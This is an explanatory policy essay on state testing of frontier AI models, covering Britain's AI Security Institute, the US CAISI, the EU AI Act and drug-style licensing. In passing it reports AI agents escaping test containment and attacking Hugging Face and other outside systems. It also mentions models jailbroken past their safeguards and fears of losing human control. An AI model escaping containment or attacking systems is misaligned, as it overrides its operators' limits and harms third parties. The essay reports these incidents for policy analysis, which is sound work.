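# State testing of frontier AI models and the role of governments in shaping AI

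## What state testing is and where it came from

State testing is the evaluation of AI models by a government body. Britain set up the first institute to do this in November 2023, and more than a dozen other governments have followed. AI companies give these institutes access to new models, often before public release, and the staff test whether a model could break into a computer network, escape its operators' control or help somebody build a biological weapon.

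People disagree about what a government should do with a worrying result. It can pass the result privately to the company, publish it, or forbid the company to sell the model. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that testing was "urgent scientific work" and "not a barrier to market access" (the right to put a product on sale). He also said that governments are not passive bystanders to AI and must use what influence they have to defend democracy.

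### What the testers test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A model therefore leaves this class when better ones appear, even though it can still do the same harm. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, acknowledges that the term is contentious and leaves room to also test narrow systems where the potential for harm is high.

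The same paper defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties. Ministers added that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for release.

Testers combine several methods because no single test is enough. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then the British institute's director and chief technology officer, describes the methods the institute used. Automated sets of hundreds of questions give a quick indication of what a model can do. In red-teaming, a specialist in a particular threat works through a scenario in depth with the model. In uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials, novices attempt a potentially harmful task, half with the AI model and half without it. If, to use invented figures, 10 in 100 finish the task unaided and 30 in 100 finish it with the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The study doesn't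 establish how much uplift is too much. Someone has to decide that separately, and much of the political conflict over state testing is about who should decide.

Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, and can also filter its inputs and outputs. Testers therefore need to find out what the model can do without its safeguards and how hard they are to bypass. Kyle said in Munich that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks that bypass safeguards.

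An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone can download such a model, run it and alter it, including by training it to stop refusing requests. If a tester finds a hole in a closed model's filters, the company can patch it the next day, but no one can recall published parameters. The AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

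### From a taskforce to a network

In April 2023 the British government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. That November, when Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government made the taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute (AISI). One reason it gave for having such a body was that most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Another was that some tests need secret knowledge. For example, a government can ask its own weapons scientists whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, which a private testing firm mostly can't do.

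Ministers made clear that the institute was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions and would not declare any system safe. Its access to models depended on pledges from the companies. A year later Ilott and Leung reported evaluations of 16 models, named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with them, and repeated that the tests were not "government safety certificates".

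By 2026 the number of models had passed 30, according to a commentary by Marta Granados Hernández for CEPA, a policy institute that works on transatlantic relations. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told her it had succeeded through early political will, freedom to operate, money and talented staff. She noted that AISI cannot impose a decision on any company or government. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for AISI, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in The Straits Times.

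The American institute came out of President Biden's executive order on AI in the autumn of 2023 (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). It sat inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and its funding was modest, with an appropriations bill offering up to $10 million to establish it. Biden's order also invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to make the companies training the largest models hand over certain safety test results. The companies ran those tests themselves, so this was not state testing. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

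In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, which was its first chair. NIST's fact sheet for the launch, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, also describes the network's first joint test. American, British and Singaporean experts led the test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They examined its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up, and its performance in several languages. The purpose was to practise joint testing, and none of these topics is very alarming. They learned that small differences in method can change the result, which matters if one government is to rely on another's findings.

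### Kyle in Munich

Kyle spoke on 14 February 2025, days after another AI summit, held in Paris, and much of the speech was about growth. He argued that AI would bring jobs, wealth and a more efficient state, but that businesses would only use AI they could trust, so security and innovation go together. The harms he listed were already happening. Hackers working for states were using AI to write malicious code, and criminals had used live deepfakes to pose as bank officials on a video call and steal $25 million.

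Kyle then renamed AISI the AI Security Institute, a name he thought closer to what most people would expect such a body to do. Its scientists would study whether AI can help with chemical and biological weapons, and would work with the National Cyber Security Centre on cyber attacks. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on research into crime, including the making of child sexual abuse images. The institute's scientists would also study how AI might undermine human control, a danger that comes from the model itself, even without a malicious user. Kyle told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed. He said it would share the results with allies but could not discuss them in public.

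The remit did not cover free speech or deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. Kyle said the staff were scientists and "not politicians – nor should they be". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as a Fairness Innovation Challenge.

Some of this was new. The institute's founding paper of 2023 set four priorities for testing. One was societal impacts, under which ministers listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy and trust in institutions. Kyle dropped bias by name. His statements and those of the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, in the UK government's press release of the day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, don't quite match this history. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change",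 and Hogarth said that the focus had been on security from the start. Some work on societal impacts has continued, as the AI Security Institute has since run large experiments on how AI models persuade people, which bears on democratic politics.

Kyle's few lines on testing described AISI accurately, because the institute had no power to keep a product off the market. They are less clear as a policy for the future. A minute earlier, Kyle had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". If a test suggested that a model carried that risk, a government that meant this would presumably want to stop the release, and the scientific work would then become a barrier to market access. Kyle did not say in the speech what would happen in that case.

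Kyle repeated his predecessors' view of agency. Michelle Donelan, the Conservative technology secretary in 2023, had written in the foreword to the founding paper that AI is "not a natural phenomenon that is happening to us". Kyle argued that governments have agency in how AI shapes society and must therefore use it to defend "our democratic way of life". He said this would take deep knowledge of the technology and democratic countries working together to keep their lead in it. He did not mention elections, the press or the courts, and the only institution he described was AISI, whose work he had just said would not cover free speech.

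On the day of the press release, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to look for uses of AI in public services and science. Kyle's department was therefore seeking to partner with a company whose models its own institute tested. That is a reason to care about who the testers answer to, though it doesn't show that anyone softened a result.

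### The American renaming

Four months later, on 3 June 2025, President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US institute would drop "safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His reason differed from Kyle's. For too long, he said, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists familiar tasks. CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign models for back doors and malign influence.

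Carvao (2025) read the new name as a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* carried the opposite view, that the core mission was continuing under another name. Continuity seems the better description of the testing. The old institute was already leading a national-security testing taskforce with the Pentagon and the National Security Agency in November 2024, and Goldman reported that by May 2026 CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. But Carvao has a point about purpose, because Lutnick also gave CAISI the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which adds trade policy to its scientific work.

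### Mythos

For about a year after the renamings, the question of what a government would do about an alarming model stayed mostly theoretical. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release widely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations and over 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could start fixing the flaws. The same day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called Wall Street's leaders to the Treasury to warn them, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s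 New AI* (2026). In Britain, a group convened by the Bank of England declared the country's finance sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). AISI tested the model within a week and found it stronger than its predecessors but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably. Still, a private company had made the decision to hold Mythos back, and no government had a settled procedure for making it. The US administration had come to office opposed to licensing AI, but by May the White House economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, was talking of an executive order under which future models would reach the public only once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", in an interview that Goldman quoted.

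Kyle's three claims still need examining. The first question is whether governments can shape AI or mostly find out what companies have already built. AISI itself has become less confident. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AISI believed AI capabilities could outrun anyone's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this view highly uncertain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The second question is whether testing can stay separate from permission to sell once a test finds something that frightens a finance ministry. The third is which tools are supposed to defend democracy if the testers are to leave free speech and bias alone.

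## Deciding whether the state should test at all

Kyle's speech and the British institute's founding paper contain the pieces of an argument for state testing, though neither puts them in order. It runs roughly like this:

1. The course of AI depends on choices that people make.
2. Some of those choices belong to governments.
3. Governments need to know the technology to choose well.
4. The companies' own tests do not tell them enough.
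5. So the state should test.

If competition between countries already determines what governments will do, step 2 fails and the testing is a waste of money. Step 5 also does not follow from step 4, because even if the companies' tests fall short, a government could pay a private laboratory to do better ones.

### Whether governments have a choice

In the foreword to the founding paper, Donelan called AI a human creation "that we have the power to shape and direct". The word "we" is a problem because people can together create something that none of them can control alone, such as a traffic jam.

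Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary of energy for science who is now at the Hoover Institution, Stanford University's policy institute, thinks that governments are in much the same position. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) distinguishes the use of AI inside a country, which he thinks governments can regulate and already do, from the development of more capable models, which he thinks no single government can hold back. He gives three reasons. Satellites can spot a uranium enrichment plant, but training an AI model looks from outside like any other heavy computing, and anyone who has a finished model can copy it in seconds. Countries also abandon agreements that reduce their wealth or military power, as he thinks they did with the climate treaties. And the same models help doctors and farmers, so voters wouldn't accept restraint for long. He calls rules that slow only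 Western companies "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

This view has affected policy. In May 2026 President Trump withdrew a planned executive order on frontier models. Lawfare traced the decision partly to a fear that "voluntary" review would become de facto licensing, with companies waiting for the government's consent even though no law required it. The fear was that this would slow American developers and give China the lead. One source explained the decision more simply, saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

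Koonin's point about detection is stronger for capable models in general than for frontier models. His example of a project that nobody could spot is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented computers. Llama 3.1 405B, which the institutes tested together in 2024, was almost six times that size, and better models have since overtaken it. He also counts the concentration of frontier development in a few companies among the legitimate reasons for public concern, but it also means that a government has only a few companies to deal with. His point about how long any restraint would last is more convincing. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, as AISI found, then a government that holds back a closed model gains only months. Those months can still be useful, since Anthropic used its head start with Mythos to let software maintainers fix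 their flaws.

More importantly, the argument from competition is about slowing development, and a test need not slow it much. AISI published its findings on Mythos within a week. Koonin himself accepts this. In *The White House Unblocks AI Development*, Koonin (2026) welcomed the order that Trump did sign on 2 June, which lets developers share frontier models with government evaluators before release. He wrote that such sharing "creates accountability without pretending to control global development". He also wants the United States to make leadership at the frontier a policy objective, which is itself a choice for a government to make.

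Alvin Graylin of Stanford and Jon Rosenwasser of the firm Four Corners Analysis argue instead that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading, but that it can regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as China and European states do. They also describe a 12 June 2026 order in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. The order may have been unwise, but it shows that the government has choices.

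So the first two steps hold in a limited form. Governments can't decide whether capable AI will exist, but they can choose which systems to buy, which networks to strengthen first and what companies on their territory must disclose. They can also sometimes affect when a model is released.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why such choices are hard to make well. To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know what they will be while the technology can still be changed, and Collingridge thought this was seldom possible. Early on, people know too little about the harms to justify control. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

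His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Now everyone knows about the harms, but so much else depends on the car that changing it means changing many other things.

Collingridge gave up on prediction and advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and undo cheaply. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) objected that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend without some forecast of what might go wrong. Croy argued that prediction is a matter of degree. People in 1908 couldn't foresee what the car would do, but people in 1990 could predict a good deal about the electric car because they already knew cars.

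Testing works in this middle ground because a new frontier model is enough like the previous one that testers know roughly what to look for. In spring 2026, for example, AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times). Testing let governments learn this without waiting for a wave of break-ins.

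But a test can only reveal harms that follow fairly directly from what a model can do. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews forty years of managing technological risk and finds that societies struggle most when the harm depends on how people respond to a technology. One of its examples is the effect of smartphones on adolescents' social lives, which no laboratory test of an early smartphone would have revealed. AI's effects on jobs, schools or trust in the news probably also depend on how people respond. AISI can measure how far a chatbot shifts someone's opinion in an experiment, but that is far from enough to know how chatbots will affect an election.

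Testing also does not keep a technology easy to change. The same article counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes, even though experts understood their rare accidents poorly. A fairly small number of competent organisations ran the dangerous equipment, and they could build in several layers of precaution. A closed AI model is somewhat similar because it stays on its developer's own computers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, so nearly all the value of testing it comes from testing beforehand.

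The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* points out that American regulators have tended to arrive late. The Food and Drug Administration followed exposés by writers such as Upton Sinclair, and the Securities and Exchange Commission dates from the Great Depression. With AI, the federal government is trying to act before a catastrophe, and the magazine calls its efforts so far "a mess". Step 3 is right that governments need knowledge, but test results are only part of it, because a government can learn that a model is dangerous and still have little idea what to do about it.

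### Company, private evaluator or state

There are three candidates for supplying the test results, and none of them is best at everything.

| | Developer | Private evaluator | State institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low, because it profits from the release | Depends on who pays and who grants access | No sales to protect, but political interests of its own |
| Secret threat information | Little | Little | Good, through intelligence and weapons agencies |
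| Skill | Highest on its own model | High within a speciality | High in Britain, uneven elsewhere |
| Speed | Can test throughout training | Quick once it has access | Quick once it has access, if it already has staff |
| Accountability to voters | None | None | Through ministers, within the limits of secrecy |

The developer knows how it trained the model and can test it at any time, but it also wants to sell it. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created AISI, said that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," The Star reported. In AISI's founding paper, the UK government gave a less familiar reason for state testing: competition law and trade secrets limit what rival companies can tell one another. A state institute that sees several companies' models can notice patterns that no single company could.

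Companies' record of disclosure so far gives some support to Sunak. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems and has not said whether it told the European Union's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute adds that unclear law may partly explain this. Companies' own tests can also harm others. CEPA describes how OpenAI's new cybersecurity models escaped the closed environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a library of AI models and data that many developers use.

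Private evaluators don't sell the models they test, and some are very good at one kind of test. METR, in Berkeley, specialises in whether models could replicate themselves without human help, and Apollo Research, in London, in whether they deceive. But they depend on the developer for access, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the developer. Private evaluators are still enough for some jobs. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) argues for a state tester partly from the finding that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and dangerous chemical and biological content. But Enkrypt AI, a private security firm, did that testing, so the example counts somewhat against the need for a government tester.

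The state's clearest advantage as a tester is its secret knowledge. Trump's order of June 2026 has the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. But the agency with this knowledge also has a conflict of interest, because it spies on foreign networks and has its own uses for a model that finds flaws in them. Jen Roberts, in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, expected the order to give the United States an offensive advantage in cyberspace.

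Governments also want investment from the companies whose models they test. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. He gave up a large gain, since at the time of the report Anthropic looked likely to reach a value of $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023. A government that hopes a company will help its economy grow can't remove its conflict of interest by selling a stake.

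*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) approaches the choice by examining auditing in nine high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. It finds that public bodies do more of the auditing where the information is sensitive, checking a company's claims is expensive, the risks are uncertain and outsiders could be badly hurt. In aviation, officials take a large part in designing the audits, collecting the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

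Frontier AI scores high on all four conditions. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in the tests that matter most for safety, especially those that let the tester see some of a model's inner workings. They would leave tests that need only the model's answers, and audits of a company's management and security, to private firms under public oversight. Their rough first estimate is that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff for this.

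The division of labour is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Stein and colleagues recorded who does the auditing in nine industries but did not measure whether the audits work. The officials who certify an aircraft can refuse the certificate, so their example is more relevant to testing with legal force than to AISI's voluntary testing.

Britain now has the expertise to test frontier models, though a common objection to state testing is that governments lack it. AISI has about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and its red team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. But AISI could easily lose this expertise, because pay below the senior leaders is capped at £145,000 and many of the staff turned down packages worth millions to work there for a while. The objection is stronger in countries with less money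 to spend on testing, and the budget of CAISI, its American counterpart, is a small fraction of AISI's.

An institute's expertise also has to reach the people who make the decisions. In 2026, after the American government held back two companies' models, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What should be done* said that even officials did not seem to know what a company had to do to satisfy them.

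In principle, voters can hold a state institute to account in a way they can't with a company. AISI answers to a minister, and the minister answers to the UK Parliament, where Kyle repeated his claims about governments' agency in a written statement. But AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so members of parliament can't read or judge it. The state still does better on accountability than the other two, mainly because they offer so little of it.

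### What a result is worth without power

AISI cannot order a company to do anything, but companies do fix some of the faults it finds, so critics go too far when they conclude that its knowledge changes nothing. Brookings describes how test results can also matter by informing buyers. Since 2017 NIST has tested facial recognition programs that developers submit voluntarily, and has ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers can compare the programs, so a developer with a bad score has a reason to improve it.

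Voluntary testing works when the buyer suffers from the product's faults. A police force that buys poor facial recognition will arrest the wrong people. But a bank that buys a chatbot loses nothing directly if the same model helps a stranger make anthrax, so it has little reason to pay more for a safer one. For the gravest risks, customers probably won't give companies the financial incentives that Brookings hopes voluntary testing will create.

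Testing may also give the state knowledge it could use to control models. Trump's June order says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says the order sets up a government benchmark for when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory system would need. Measurement does make licensing easier, and people who fear de facto licensing see this as a reason not to start. But the American government has since held back models without a clear standard, so refusing to measure does not protect against interference.

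The critics are right about one remaining case. If a company releases a model despite a bad test result, a voluntary tester can only warn ministers and the public.

A related objection is that governments of countries without leading AI companies have little power over the developers. Britain's AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos, but Britain has advantages that most countries could not copy. Google DeepMind is in London, and CEPA traces AISI's partnership with the American government to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Even Britain's access depends on American consent. CEPA also warns that companies will face overlapping tests if every government tries to run its own.

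A test result can still be useful to a government that has no influence over the developer. If a model can break into the kind of network that a country's hospitals use, the health ministry needs to know, wherever the model came from. For a small country, this is a reason to take part in other countries' tests and contribute what it knows best, such as its own languages, but a poor reason to build its own AISI.

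Official testing may also make companies look safer than they are. The founding paper warned that evaluations may fail to find the limits of what a model can do, but a customer may hear only that the government has tested it. AISI has found major safety gaps in Claude and Gemini, which people use every day. Secrecy makes this worse, because the public can learn that a test took place without learning how it went. Institutes could reduce the problem by routinely publishing how long they had with each model, what access they got and what they left untested, which they do not yet do.

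### Testing models or inspecting companies

Koonin also argues that making safety tests a condition of release is unlikely to work, because the risks are too broad, people can use a model in too many ways and the technology changes too fast. All of this is true. Testers look for the dangers they have thought of. A model that fails at a task may succeed when somebody gives it better tools, and a finding may be out of date within six months.

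These are reasons to distrust a reassuring result, but they weaken an alarming one much less. If testers have watched a model break into a well-defended network, they know it can do so, however many other risks they failed to examine. Koonin's criticism therefore rules out using tests to certify that a model is safe, but testing can still serve as what the founding paper called an "early warning system".

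In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, the computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) asks why we should regulate AI on that basis. This is a fair objection to banning a model merely because it could do harm, but a weaker one to finding out what it can do, particularly since a company can run thousands of copies of the model at once for people it has never met.

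In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law cover large developers as a whole, perhaps those that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research. They accept that some rules might concern the properties of models, but a model test will miss risks that have nothing to do with those properties, such as the theft of a company's secret methods or sabotage by an insider. The attack on Hugging Face supports their case, since it came out of OpenAI's own testing and no customer was involved.

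Others complain that tests for extreme dangers neglect everyday harms such as discrimination. The Center for Data Innovation reasonably replies that those harms depend on how people use a system and that other laws can deal with them, so frontier laws should cover only exceptional risks.

Koonin's position ends up close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's. He would require companies to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, their red-team findings and any incidents, and to show them in confidence to a government body similar to a bank examiner. That body could also require fixes, which is more power than AISI has. But an examiner who reads that a red team found nothing serious has to judge whether the team tried hard enough. Officials who had never attacked such a model themselves would probably struggle to do that, so even Koonin's alternative needs a state that knows how to test.

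## Choosing between testing, licensing and product regulation

A government that decides to test AI models must also decide what happens after a bad result. Euro NCAP, a European safety body, crash-tests new cars and rates them with stars, but a carmaker can still sell a car that earns none. European law also requires crash tests, which use much the same barriers and dummies, and a carmaker can't sell a car that fails them. Only the legal requirement is market-access regulation, meaning a rule that a product must satisfy to go on sale or remain on sale.

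Kyle was describing British law in 2025 when he said that testing is "not a barrier to market access", and his remark can't be true of all testing. The strictest form of market-access regulation is licensing, or approval regulation, under which a company may not release a product until an authority has judged the test results and given permission. Several arrangements fall between licensing and the British approach.

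| | AISI | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems | Drug licensing | China: public AI services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No powers of its own; company pledges | AI Act, in force | AI Act, duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Statute | Regulations of 2022 and 2023 |
| Burden of proof | None | Provider shows compliance; Commission justifies a restriction | Provider | Company | Provider |
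| Does release wait? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear on paper; yes in practice |
| What a bad result triggers | A private warning | Talks, then a request to fix, restrict or withdraw, with fines for refusal | No sale until the provider fixes the fault | Refusal, or approval for limited use | No registration, so no public launch |
| What the public sees | Whatever AISI chooses to publish | Summary of training content; list of the riskiest models | Database entry for many uses | Label and official reviews of approved drugs | List of registered services |
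| Who can appeal | Nobody, as there is no decision | Provider, to the EU's Court of Justice | Provider, against a refused certificate | Company, at a hearing and then in court | Provider, in principle, under general administrative law |

The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive, which happens often with frontier models. Suppose testers can't tell whether a model failed to break into a network because it lacked the skill or because they gave it poor tools. In Britain and the EU, the company can release the model anyway. A drug regulator in the same position would ask for a better test, and the company would have to wait.

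### Testing without powers

Companies have less reason to hide faults from AISI because it can't block their products. But its lack of powers also lets them decide which models it sees, and when.

Open-weight models are different because AISI can download them without asking anybody. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way, but they were already out, so its findings came too late to affect their release. A developer who thinks AISI has published a wrong result also has no formal way to challenge it, which is a problem if customers take the result seriously.

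### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains two regimes that people often run together.

The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if companies sell them for uses on its list, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, or if they serve as safety parts in products such as medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the provider does the check itself and signs a declaration, so the assessment usually isn't a licence. An outside body has to check some biometric systems and many of the products. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed the high-risk duties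 to 2027 and 2028.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and these cover frontier models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do damage across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the Commission publishes a list of these models and that a provider can argue its model doesn't belong on it.

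Under *Article 55*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must also reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Act therefore makes testing compulsory but has the developer do it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has said that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts, but Article 55 doesn't mention them. That requirement comes from a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that doesn't sign the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying (activeMind.legal's *Article 55* gives the wording).

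None of this requires permission to release. If the Commission is unhappy with a model, it can take four steps:

1. It can request documents and information, under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act.
2. It can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model and its source code, under *Article 92*.
3. It can request that the provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, under *Article 93*.
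4. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101*.

The third step is only a request, backed by a fine for refusing that could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. It is a little odd that the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" to demand that a provider mitigate a systemic risk, but can ask for a recall, which is far more drastic, if it finds the step "necessary and appropriate". A court would presumably expect more. Before it fines a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's answer. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and it can review every other Commission decision under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out.

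It is less clear whether the Commission can examine a model before release. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can. But Article 92 doesn't state this, and the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a company with a finished but unreleased model could argue that the power doesn't yet apply to it.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and so far it has mostly used them to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor models after release. Others went to more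 than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

News then broke that AI agents had attacked outside systems during OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 6 November, the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents they had had and which had taken place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had filed reports, but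 that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

None of these accounts, the latest from 2 December, mentions a fine or a restriction, though four months is early for either. Still, a regulator that learns about escaped agents from the press is badly placed to decide which model to recall. Virkkunen seems to want a stricter rule than the one she enforces. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes her saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

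### Approval on the model of drug licensing

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a two-part process. The regulator makes a company test its product before taking a further step, such as releasing it, and then uses the data to decide whether the company may take all or part of that step. The definition excludes permits that require no tests, and rules that make a company report test results to an official who can't refuse permission. It is narrower than what people who want an "FDA for AI" often mean, which is only that somebody should check models before release.

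A drug company tests a new molecule on animals and then on people, in trials the regulator can follow. It then submits a huge dossier, and the regulator approves or rejects the drug. After approval, the regulator can demand further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

The regulator's veto changes how companies behave long before the decision. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would, so the company runs more tests and runs them the way the regulator prefers. Newer drugs also earn more than old ones, so even a rich company wants to stay on good terms with the people who will judge its next product. Carpenter and Ezell add that the trials are the system's main cost and that the agency's decision costs little by comparison.

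They then ask what has to be true for this to work, and find that frontier AI fits badly in several places.

A drug molecule stays the same, so doctors can pool results from thousands of patients. But developers and customers keep changing a model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and any of these changes may alter the risk. The regulator therefore needs to know when a changed model counts as a new one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every modification creates a new model.

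Drug regulators also know roughly what can go wrong. They have measured liver damage for decades and can estimate its probability. Experts can name some of AI's dangers but can't say how likely they are (economists call this Knightian uncertainty), and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use.

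A drug trial is hard to hide because it involves hospitals, patients and outside statisticians. AI companies can test in private, and they have reasons not to share everything. Banks also have secrets, but American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, compared with AISI's staff of about 100.

Finally, a rejected drug sits unused and harms nobody, but somebody can steal a rejected model and run it. Developers in other countries may also ignore the rule. Carpenter and Ezell see a partial remedy, since large training runs need so much computing power that data centre owners could notice them.

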